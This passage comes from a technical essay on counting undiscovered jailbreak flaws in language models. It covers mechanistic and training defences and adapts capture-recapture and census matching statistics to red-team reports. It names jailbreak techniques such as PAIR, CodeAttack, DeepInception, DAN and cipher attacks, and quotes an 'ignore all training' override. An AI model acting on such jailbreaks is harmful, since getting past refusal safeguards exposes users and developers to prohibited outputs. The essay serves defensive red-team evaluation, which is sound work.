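A stronger test is whether a change to the activations that stops one attack also stops the other. By this test, Ball and colleagues' 13 effective jailbreak types on Vicuna 13B would almost count as a single flaw, and any estimate from the merged list would be very low.

But an intervention can stop two attacks just by making the model refuse more often. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that starts the model's reply with the beginning of a compliant answer. In the best settings, steering with the harmfulness direction restored refusal for 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Ball and colleagues' random vector doesn't rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to affect refusal specifically. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found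 that vectors meant to change other behaviours can alter jailbreak success by interfering with refusal. Better controls would be to test the intervention on harmless requests and to compare it with a vector for an unrelated behaviour.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreak and harmless prompts left different patterns in the activations of eight models. They then made a version of Llama 3.1 8B skip the layers where the jailbreak pattern was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

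The result is promising as a defence but is weak evidence about whether two jailbreaks share a flaw. Kadali and Papalexakis compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts, not with each other, and they caution that a layer where jailbreaks and harmless prompts differ doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. They also wanted any improvement to come from their method, so they chose a version of Llama from which someone had already removed the safety mechanisms, which left the jailbreaks few safeguards to defeat.

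Smaller interventions should be more specific, but they don't always work. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, traced how features influenced each other in Llama 2 7B. In their main experiment, only four of 30 attacks succeeded, and switching off the three features that seemed most important stopped none of those four. The amount of safety-feature suppression also didn't predict which attacks would succeed. The comparisons were rough because the harmless prompt was often on a different topic from the attack. For example, one pair matched a question about photosynthesis with an order to ignore all training.

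### Repairing both attacks with one round of training

For a language model, the closest equivalent of the common-repair test for software is further training. Chua and colleagues tested different kinds of training against the same four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, PAP (which tries to persuade the model) and DeepInception (which places the request inside layers of fiction).

Their own method, HARC, trains the model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B and the share of prompts refused on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

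| Training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47% | 66% | 25% | 35% | 11% |
| Examples of refusals | 5% | 4% | 9% | 46% | 24% |
| RepBend | 1% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 88% |
| HARC | 6% | 1% | 1% | 29% | 4% |
| HARC and DPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% |

Suppose a reviewer considers an attack repaired if it succeeds less than 10% of the time. HARC repairs three of the four attacks but not CodeAttack, which suggests at least two flaws. When HARC is combined with DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, it repairs all four, suggesting one flaw. The model under test is the same in both cases, so the count depends on how powerful the repair is.

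The grouping also depends on the cut-off. On Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC reduced PAIR's success rate from 75% to 14%, PAP's to 4% and DeepInception's to 1%. The 10% rule would now separate PAIR from the other two, but a 15% rule would not. RepBend reduced the success rates of all four attacks to 3% or less on this model, but the model refused every harmless prompt on XSTest, much as a software patch can stop an attack by disabling the vulnerable feature.

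Even a well-targeted round of training can teach the model several things and so remove several flaws at once, just as one software update can fix several bugs. If the bookshop trains its chatbot on refused requests in verse and in Welsh, both attacks may stop working, but that doesn't show that they exploited the same flaw. HARC also drew DAN and PAIR towards the same region of activations as plain harmful requests, although the two attacks had different effects on the original model.

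A reviewer could run a narrower test by training the model to resist only team A's attack, using many different requests, and checking whether team B's attack still works. The reviewer would then repeat the test from the original model with the attacks swapped. If either round stops both attacks without making the model refuse more harmless requests, this is fairly good evidence of a shared weakness. It isn't conclusive, since the model may learn a general lesson from one attack that also protects it against the other.

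A failed repair is ambiguous too. CodeAttack's activations were nearly perpendicular to both directions that HARC strengthens, so there was little for the training to strengthen. The failure shows that HARC can't stop CodeAttack, but a different single repair might still stop all four attacks.

### Explaining jailbreaks one at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that explanations covering all jailbreaks can be too coarse. A strategy may work for a request about violence but not for one about hacking, and different strategies may change different concepts inside the model.

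The LOCA method starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. At each step, it replaces the value of one concept at one token in the jailbreak with the value from the refused request, choosing the replacement it estimates will bring the first output token closest to the original refusal. It then recalculates and repeats. On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal after six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

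A reviewer could compare two findings by the changes that restore refusal in each. This would be more specific than using one large steering vector, but would again require a rule for how many changes must agree. LOCA also picks the best change at each step, so a different set might restore refusal just as well. Two findings of one flaw could then have different lists of changes, which would lead to a splitting error.

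Many real jailbreaks may not have a single mechanism. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers. Nineteen used ciphers, and the set ranged from simple attacks to combinations of several strategies. Two combined attacks could share one mechanism and differ in another, just as an English limerick and a Welsh limerick share a verse form but differ in language.

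### Whether mechanism is ready to use as a matching rule

The reason to match findings by internal mechanism is that the mechanism comes closest to a root cause. Developers want to know which failures share a weakness, because repairing it should also stop attacks that nobody has tried. Researchers can test an explanation of the mechanism by changing the model's activations.

The case against matching findings by mechanism is that current tools can't show where one mechanism ends and another begins. The number of mechanisms changes with the layer, the token, the strength of the intervention and the choice of repair. No study described here measures how often matching by mechanism wrongly splits or merges findings, and this would be difficult to measure without a model whose flaws the researchers already know.

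At present, internal evidence seems more useful for reviewing disputed pairs than for calculating the whole overlap. A reviewer has good reason to keep two attacks separate if, at several layers and for many requests, one hides the harm from the model and the other suppresses only the refusal. The fact that both reduce refusal is a weak reason to merge them, since almost any successful jailbreak has to do that.

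Outside red teams often can't collect this evidence. Most of the internal studies here use open models, whose activations anyone can inspect, but a team testing a commercial model usually sees only its replies. Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC on closed models because it requires access to the model's internals. The teams could run their prompts on an open model, but the same prompt may work differently there. A developer could compare the activations for them, but it would then control a count that affects how safe its own product appears.

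Access to the main model may not be enough to match findings by mechanism, because a commercial system can also include separate filters, such as the classifiers in Anthropic's challenge. If a prompt succeeds because a filter failed to block it, the main model's activations won't show that flaw.

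## Correcting for matching errors and testing how much they matter

All of these matching rules produce errors, so an estimate of undiscovered flaws needs a correction, or at least a test of how much the errors could have changed it. Wildlife biologists have tried to use capture records alone to correct for misidentified animals. Census statisticians recheck a sample of matches by hand. Red teams could use either approach, but their findings often violate the assumptions of the biologists' models.

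### Inferring the error rate from surplus singletons

In 2005, Lukacs and Burnham proposed a model that estimates the error rate and the population size together. Most ghosts are singletons, so a surplus of singletons over what the rest of the data would predict indicates how often identification failed.

Suppose five red teams search a model with 100 flaws. Each team has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw, and the reviewers mistakenly file 5% of the findings as new flaws. The expected counts are roughly as follows.

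| Times found | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on record | 38 | 34 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| Real flaws | 28 | 34 | 21 | 6 | 1 |

The reviewers see only the first row. But the entries found two or more times fit a pattern that predicts 28 singletons, so about ten of the 38 observed are probably ghosts, an error rate of about 5% across roughly 200 findings. Without those ten entries, the estimated total is about 99, compared with 113 from a model that ignores errors.

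Lukacs and Burnham build this reasoning into the probability of each capture history. Let $p_i$ be the chance of first recording an animal on occasion $i$, $c_i$ the chance of recording it again, and $\alpha$ the chance of identifying it correctly the first time. An animal first recorded on occasion $k$ and seen again later has the probability

$$\left[\prod_{i<k}(1-p_i)\right] p_k\,\alpha \prod_{i>k} c_i^{h_i}(1-c_i)^{1-h_i}$$

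where $h_i$ is 1 if it was recorded on occasion $i$ and 0 if not. For an entry recorded only on occasion $k$, the probability is

$$\left[\prod_{i<k}(1-p_i)\right] p_k\left[\alpha\prod_{i>k}(1-c_i) + (1-\alpha)\right]$$

The last bracket covers the two explanations for a singleton. Either the animal is real and nobody caught it again, or the entry is a ghost, which the model assumes can never reappear. The model also assumes that every animal has a unique tag and that an error never produces another animal's tag.

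They tested the model on the simulated five-occasion surveys described earlier, with capture probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 and 200 populations for each of the 25 combinations of capture probability and error rate. Its bias was often half that of the standard models, and the 95% intervals contained the true population about as often as they should. The model did worst at a capture probability of 0.1, where an animal has only an 8% chance of being caught more than once. With so few recaptures, the model sometimes failed to reach a reasonable estimate.

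Later researchers found that these formulas mishandled an animal misidentified at its first capture and ignored the connection between an animal's record and its ghosts. The corrected version gives each animal a hidden history with one digit per occasion, where 0 means not caught, 1 means caught and identified, and 2 means caught and misidentified. *Probit models for capture–recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (McClintock, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) lists all 27 hidden histories for three occasions. For example, an animal with the history 210 leaves two records that look like different animals, one caught only on the first occasion and one only on the second. This history has probability $p_1(1-\alpha)\,p_2\,\alpha\,(1-p_3)$. The fitting program weighs the combinations of hidden histories that could have produced the observed records.

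### Too few repeat findings

The repaired model still needs a lot of data. *Maximum likelihood estimation for model Mt,α for capture-recapture data with misidentification* (Vale, Fewster and colleagues, 2014) presents a fast way to fit it and reports 500 simulations for each setting. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square error) for a population of 400 animals, with eight sampling occasions and 3% of captures misidentified.

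| Chance of capture on each occasion | Model that ignores misidentification | Model that estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% |

With frequent captures, the correction works very well, whereas none of the 95% intervals from the model that ignored errors contained the true population size. With rare captures, the correction nearly doubles the typical error. Most entries are then singletons anyway, and the model can't distinguish frequent identification failures from rare captures as the cause.

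For populations of about this size and error rate, Vale and colleagues suggest a rough minimum of 40% of the animals caught being caught more than once. In the original two-team example, only 12 of the 58 flaws (21%) appear on both lists. Even with more overlap, the model couldn't be fitted to two teams, because two lists provide only three counts (flaws found only by A, only by B, and by both), while the model has four unknowns: the total, each team's chance of finding a flaw, and the error rate. The method therefore requires at least three teams, and preferably more.

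Outside information about the error rate can partly make up for sparse data. Fraysse, Choquet and colleagues (2023), in *Population size estimation with capture-recapture in presence of individual misidentification*, simulated surveys with five, seven or nine occasions. At a capture rate of 10%, the model never produced a stable estimate with five occasions, and with nine its average bias was over 30%. They then added the result of an imagined test of the identification procedure on 100 known individuals. With this information, the model always produced a stable estimate, and at a 10% capture rate it underestimated the population by about 10% on average. When the imagined test made identification look less reliable than it was, the underestimate grew to as much as 32%.

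A red team often reports the same flaw several times, which the earlier models don't allow for. *Population size estimation when multiple samples carrying the risk of misidentification* (Fraysse, Choquet and Pradel, 2026) extends the model to cover several samples from one animal on the same occasion. In simulations, the extended model had little or no bias at capture rates of 20% or more, but at 10% its estimates could fall below half the true population.

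They also applied it to six years of otter droppings from Germany. Ignoring misidentification gave estimates up to 30% higher. Lukacs and Burnham's original version was unsuitable and failed badly. In 2010 it implied nearly 18 misidentifications, but there were only five singletons, so there could have been at most five ghosts under the model's assumptions. Under the new model, every singleton in every year was probably a ghost. That is plausible for otters, though much less so for jailbreaks, because an otter can leave 30 droppings a day, so a real one is unlikely to turn up only once in five days.

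### Why singletons are a poor guide to red-team errors

Flaws that are hard to find also produce singletons. An earlier example had 50 easy flaws, which each team finds with a probability of 0.6, and 50 hard ones, with a probability of 0.1. If five teams search and the reviewers make no matching errors, about 20 flaws appear only once, and 16 of those are hard. The flaws found at least twice are nearly all easy, and the number of teams that found each one implies only about five singletons. The misidentification model would treat the other 15 as ghosts and estimate a total of 56. A model that ignores matching errors gives 73, which is also too low but closer to the true total of 100.

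The ten scans of Pillow, the image library, raise the same problem with real data. The scans reported 243 locations, each in 5.5 of the ten runs on average. If every location had the same chance of appearing, about one would be a singleton, but 55 were. Under the misidentification model, nearly all of these would be the result of splitting errors, but matching by location made such errors very unlikely.

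McClintock and colleagues partly address this by estimating misidentification and unequal chances of capture in the same model. The model gave a reliable estimate for a laboratory population of salamanders whose true size was known, and it found signs of both problems in a survey of black bears in Michigan. Vale and colleagues doubt that combining the two is generally wise, because each part of such a model is already imprecise and the two effects can be confused with each other. Separating them would be hard with red-team data, because a few teams would have to supply enough repeat findings.

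Two reviewers could also create the same ghost. If the reviewers for teams A and B both file haiku attacks separately from other verse, the haiku entry has findings from two teams, and the model counts it as real. Fraysse and colleagues expect their model to overestimate the population when errors repeat in this way. They could allow for repeated ghosts, but they think the model would have very little power to detect them.

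Merging errors break the assumptions in a different way, because the model has no hidden history in which one animal is recorded as another. Bonner, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *Extending the Latent Multinomial Model with Complex Error Processes*, developed a version for estimating survival, not population size, among snakes whose brands can be misread as those of other snakes. It requires a list of every brand in use, and red teams have no such list of flaws.

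A bad matching rule can distort a population estimate even when the model allows for misidentification. Vale and colleagues had 132 DNA samples from male southern right whales, tested at 13 markers. When they required a match at all 13, only one recapture remained. The misidentification model then estimated that 9% of identifications were correct and that the population was 51, the lowest number the data allowed. A looser matching rule gave a population estimate of 306.

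### Leaving singletons out

If most ghosts are singletons, a simpler remedy is to drop every singleton and estimate the total from the remaining entries. The estimator must allow for the omission by dividing by the chance of finding a flaw at least twice, instead of at least once:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\text{entries found at least twice}}{\Pr(\text{found at least twice})}$$

In the first five-team example, 62 entries remain. Their pattern implies that each team has a probability of about 0.38 of correctly recording any given flaw, so the chance that at least two teams do so is 0.63. The estimated total number of flaws is 62 / 0.63, or about 99.

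In *Ghostbusting*, Kodi, Howard and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea for camera surveys that also use the position of each camera. They simulated surveys and added ghosts equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the animals detected. With 30% ghosts, the standard method overestimated the population by 43% to 71%. Leaving out singletons reduced the bias but made the estimates less precise. Where cameras detected animals often, leaving out singletons gave about the same overall error as the standard method at 10% ghosts and clearly less at 20% and 30%. Where detections were rare, leaving out singletons was the better choice only at 30% ghosts.

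Kodi and colleagues then compared the methods on two snow leopard surveys in Mongolia.

| Site | Animals recorded | Singletons | Standard estimate | Estimate without singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munkhkhairkhan | 19 | 8 | 33.1 | 26.6 |
| Tost | 22 | 3 | 24.0 | 22.2 |

They think identification errors probably inflated the Munkhkhairkhan estimate. This was the first survey there, while researchers had followed the Tost leopards for years. However, the standard errors at Munkhkhairkhan are 8.8 and 10.5, so a difference of 6.5 is weak evidence. Kodi and colleagues warn that many singletons don't necessarily mean many ghosts, and their statistical test for ghosts had little power.

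Dropping singletons, like modelling the errors, gives too low an estimate when some flaws are hard to find. With 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, both methods give an estimate of 56. For the Pillow scans, dropping singletons gives about 188 locations, fewer than the 243 that the runs reported. With only two teams, it leaves just the 12 flaws that both teams found, so there is no way to estimate how many they missed.

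Deleting data can also push an estimate below a known minimum. In three of the six otter surveys, the method without singletons estimated fewer animals than the researchers had definitely recorded, partly because it discards even animals seen several times on a single occasion. For this reason, Fraysse and colleagues prefer to model the errors.

### Replacing the singleton count

Chiu and Chao keep the other counts but replace the number of singletons with an estimate. The derivation is that of the Chao estimator with each count moved up by one, so the types seen twice and three times give the number of singletons:

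$$\tilde{f}_1 = \frac{2(n-2)\,f_2^2}{3(n-1)\,f_3}$$

Chiu and Chao use $n$ for the number of DNA sequences. The same derivation works for red teams if $n$ is the number of teams and no team counts a flaw twice. In the first five-team example, $f_2$ is 34 and $f_3$ is 21, so the formula gives 27.5 singletons instead of the recorded 38. This lowers the Chao estimate from 117 to 98.

The full method adds a correction based on types seen four times. This correction is close to zero when all flaws are equally easy to find. Even with the correction, the method gives 59 for the model with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws. It estimates that this model has about eight genuine singletons, but all 20 are genuine.

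Chiu and Chao suggest treating a gap between the observed and estimated singleton counts as a sign of sequencing errors. For red teams, such a gap would be a reason to recheck the singletons, but not enough evidence to call them ghosts.

The replacement formula depends on reliable counts of types seen two, three and four times, but those counts can be very small in a red-team exercise. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* applied the method to insect DNA and removed the surplus singletons at random. The original calculation gave negative numbers in a few sparse samples, so the researchers had to adjust it.

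### Checking the matches by hand

Vale and colleagues compared how much laboratory work was needed to reach the same accuracy by modelling errors or by fixing them. Assuming that testing every singleton's DNA once more would remove all the errors, they found that retesting always required much less work than the model. If each singleton needed two more tests, the model required less work for rough estimates but not for precise ones. For red teams, this suggests checking singletons against the other entries before trying a more elaborate estimator.

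Census statisticians do something similar when they recheck a sample of their matches. The recheck gives an estimate of both kinds of matching error, which they use to correct the overlap:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{\text{observed matches} - \text{false matches}}{1 - \text{missed-match rate}}$$

In the earlier example with three missed matches, the reviewers found nine matches, so the estimate was 133. If a recheck shows no false matches and a missed-match rate of 25%, the corrected overlap is 9 / 0.75 = 12 and the estimate returns to 100.

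This approach goes back to Ding and Fienberg's work on the census in 1994. As Račinskij explains, they use a high-quality rematch of a subsample to estimate $\alpha$, the chance of linking a record to its true partner, and $\beta$, the chance of linking a record that has no partner. Their model implies

$$\hat{m} = \frac{m^* - \beta\, n_A}{\alpha - \beta}$$

where $m^*$ is the observed overlap and $n_A$ the length of the first list. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at zero, this is again 9 / 0.75.

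The correction reduces bias but does not eliminate it. In simulations by Dasylva and colleagues, ignoring linkage errors made the estimate 4% to 6% too low, while Ding and Fienberg's correction made it a little under 2% too high. Dasylva and colleagues' method estimates the errors from how many links each record has, so it needs no manual checks. Its bias was below 0.5%, but two red teams' short lists would provide little data for estimating the errors.

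*Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* describes a method that does not require deciding which records match. In the same simulations, its bias was almost zero in one scenario and about −8% in another. The method also relies on the assumptions of a standard record-linkage model, which nobody has tested on jailbreak reports.

### Finding the matches that reviewers missed

If the reviewers recheck 100 of the 1,191 unlinked pairs at random, they have a 77% chance of finding none of the three missed matches and leaving the estimate at 133. If they find one, they have to count it as about 12 missed matches, which lowers the estimate to 57.

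Račinskij samples records instead of pairs. A reviewer would take ten of team A's 40 flaws and search team B's whole list for each one. This is quicker than judging 300 separate pairs, because a reviewer who understands one of A's flaws can scan B's list for it. The reviewer would count each missed match as +1 and each false match as −1, and multiply the total by 40 / 10. But with only ten flaws in the sample, the reviewer would still have a 41% chance of finding none of the three missed matches.

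The check therefore adds uncertainty of its own. Račinskij adds a term for it to the usual variance, which is the square of the standard error given earlier:

$$V(\hat{N}) \approx \text{SE}(\hat{N})^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(p_A\,p_B)^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimated matching error, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are again the detection rates. In the two-team example, the standard error is about 19 with perfect matching. It rises to about 31 if the reviewers recheck 10 of A's flaws, and to about 23 if they recheck 20. The lists are short enough that they may as well recheck all 40.

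Račinskij's simulations show a similar trade-off on lists of 700 to 900 records. Rechecking 10% or 20% of the first list removed nearly all the bias, which had been as high as 4.5%. He says the standard error becomes two to three times that of perfect matching, but in some of his results it rises more than fivefold. He also assumed that the recheck detects every error.

Longer lists need a more targeted sample. A program could rank the unlinked pairs by similarity, and the reviewers could then check all the most similar pairs and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they check the top 60 pairs and find all three missed matches, then check 100 of the remaining 1,131 and find none. This is only weak evidence that the overlap is 12. If the remaining pairs contained ten more true matches, a random sample of 100 would still have a 40% chance of missing them all, and the correct estimate would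 be 55 instead of 100. Ranking the pairs in several ways, such as by prompt, output and tactic, should leave fewer true matches among the pairs that the reviewers only sample.

Another way to estimate the missed-match rate is to test the reviewers on pairs already known to reveal the same flaw. If they miss ten of 40 such pairs, the estimated rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 38%. With nine observed matches, the corrected estimate is about 118 at the low end of that interval and 82 at the high end. The test pairs have to be as difficult to match as the real ones. If they are harder, the correction adds too many matches, which is how the misleading test in Fraysse and colleagues' simulations made their estimates too low.

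### When expert reviewers disagree

A recheck also needs a trustworthy standard. Bonner and colleagues checked the brands on their snakes against electronic tags under the skin. Of nine recaptured snakes, the technician who had applied the brands identified eight correctly, and a second technician identified six. Without the tags, the researchers could not have told which technician was right when the two disagreed.

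Suppose two red-team reviewers both accept ten matches and disagree about four more. The overlap is then between 10 and 14, and the estimate falls from 120 to 86 as the overlap rises. A majority vote with a third reviewer would produce a single number but hide that range. Both reviewers can also miss the same difficult match, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

When two reviewers disagree about whether findings match, the right response depends on why. If one thinks that two prompts exploit the same weakness and the other doesn't, a test might settle it, such as training the model to resist one attack and checking whether the other still works. If they agree on how both attacks work but disagree about whether a limerick attack and a haiku attack should count as one flaw, more testing won't help, because they are defining a flaw differently. They should estimate the number of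 undiscovered flaws separately for each definition.

A developer who can't do a thorough recheck can still calculate how many matching errors would change a decision. With nine observed matches, the estimate is 72 undiscovered flaws. If the developer would release the model only with an estimate below 30, the decision would change only if the reviewers had missed at least five matches. It is easier to judge whether they missed that many than to estimate an exact error rate.

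### Estimates under four matching rules

Reviewers can also run the whole calculation under several matching rules. The table uses invented counts and Chapman's formula.

| What counts as one flaw | Team A | Team B | Overlap | Estimated total | Estimated undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact prompt | 40 | 30 | 0 | 1,270 | 1,200 |
| A family of similar prompts | 22 | 18 | 6 | 61 | 27 |
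| A prohibited behaviour | 10 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| An internal mechanism | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Every row uses the same findings, but the estimated number of undiscovered flaws ranges from zero to 1,200. Each row estimates the size of a different population (prompts, families, behaviours or mechanisms), so this range is not an error bar. For example, a model can have 61 prompt families that exploit three mechanisms. The average of the four totals, 337, doesn't describe the size of any of these populations.

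The top and bottom rows are also the least informative. In the top row, the teams' findings don't overlap, so their data put no upper limit on the number of prompts. Chapman's formula gives 1,270 only because it adds one to the overlap, and a single shared prompt would cut that to about 635. In the bottom row, both teams found the same three mechanisms, so the formula gives three. The reviewers could have merged several mechanisms into each of those entries, and the estimate would still imply that the teams had found everything.

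Changing the matching rule does measure matching error when the population stays the same. Vale and colleagues were counting male whales under every rule they tried. Requiring all 13 DNA markers to match gave an estimate of 6,148 whales from the standard model (interval 1,226 to 31,386), while requiring at least nine gave 306 (interval 212 to 443). Both numbers estimate the same population, and the data gave a good reason to prefer the second. Of 8,646 pairs of samples, 20 matched at nine or more markers, none at seven or eight, and nearly all the rest at four or fewer. This gap suggests that the nine-marker rule separated true matches from chance ones.

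Red-team reviewers could look for the same kind of gap in the similarity scores before choosing a threshold. If there isn't one, they can vary the threshold within a single row of the table. For prompt families, suppose a slightly stricter threshold gives an overlap of five and a slightly looser one gives seven, with the other counts unchanged. The estimate is then 72 with the stricter threshold and 54 with the looser one. This range is a fair indication of how much the choice of threshold matters, though it leaves out chance variation in what the teams found.

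The right row depends on the decision. A developer planning to block known prompts needs the second row, and a regulator checking for prohibited behaviours needs the third.

### What a published estimate should disclose

To interpret an estimate of undiscovered flaws, readers need to know how the reviewers matched the findings. Microbiologists face the same problem with software that cleans DNA data. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes that one common program, DADA2, removes singletons and another, DEBLUR, keeps them. It recommends naming the program used, because the choice can change the estimated number of species. A red team's report should describe its matching method at least as specifically. The table shows what the report might contain for the two-team example, with some invented details.

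| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The unit | One kind of disguise that gets a forbidden request through |
| The matching rule | Same disguise after removing the request, fixed before anyone compared the lists |
| Findings before and after removing duplicates | Team A: 65 findings, 40 flaws. Team B: 48 findings, 30 flaws |
| Findings left out | Six that the reviewers couldn't classify |
| Observed overlap | Nine flaws |
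| The recheck | All 40 of A's flaws against B's list: three missed matches, no false ones |
| Disputed matches | None after the recheck |
| Estimated total | 133 before correction, 100 after |
| 95% interval | 63 to 137, assuming that the corrected matches are right |
| Other thresholds and units | A separate estimate for each |
| Links between the teams | No shared prompts, but both used the same published list of tactics |

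With more than two teams, the report should also give the number of flaws found once, twice, three times and so on. Other researchers could then try leaving out the singletons, or replacing their count, without having to see any prompts. To test a different matching rule, they would need the findings themselves. A developer may not want to publish working jailbreaks, but it could give them to an outside reviewer and publish that reviewer's counts beside its own.
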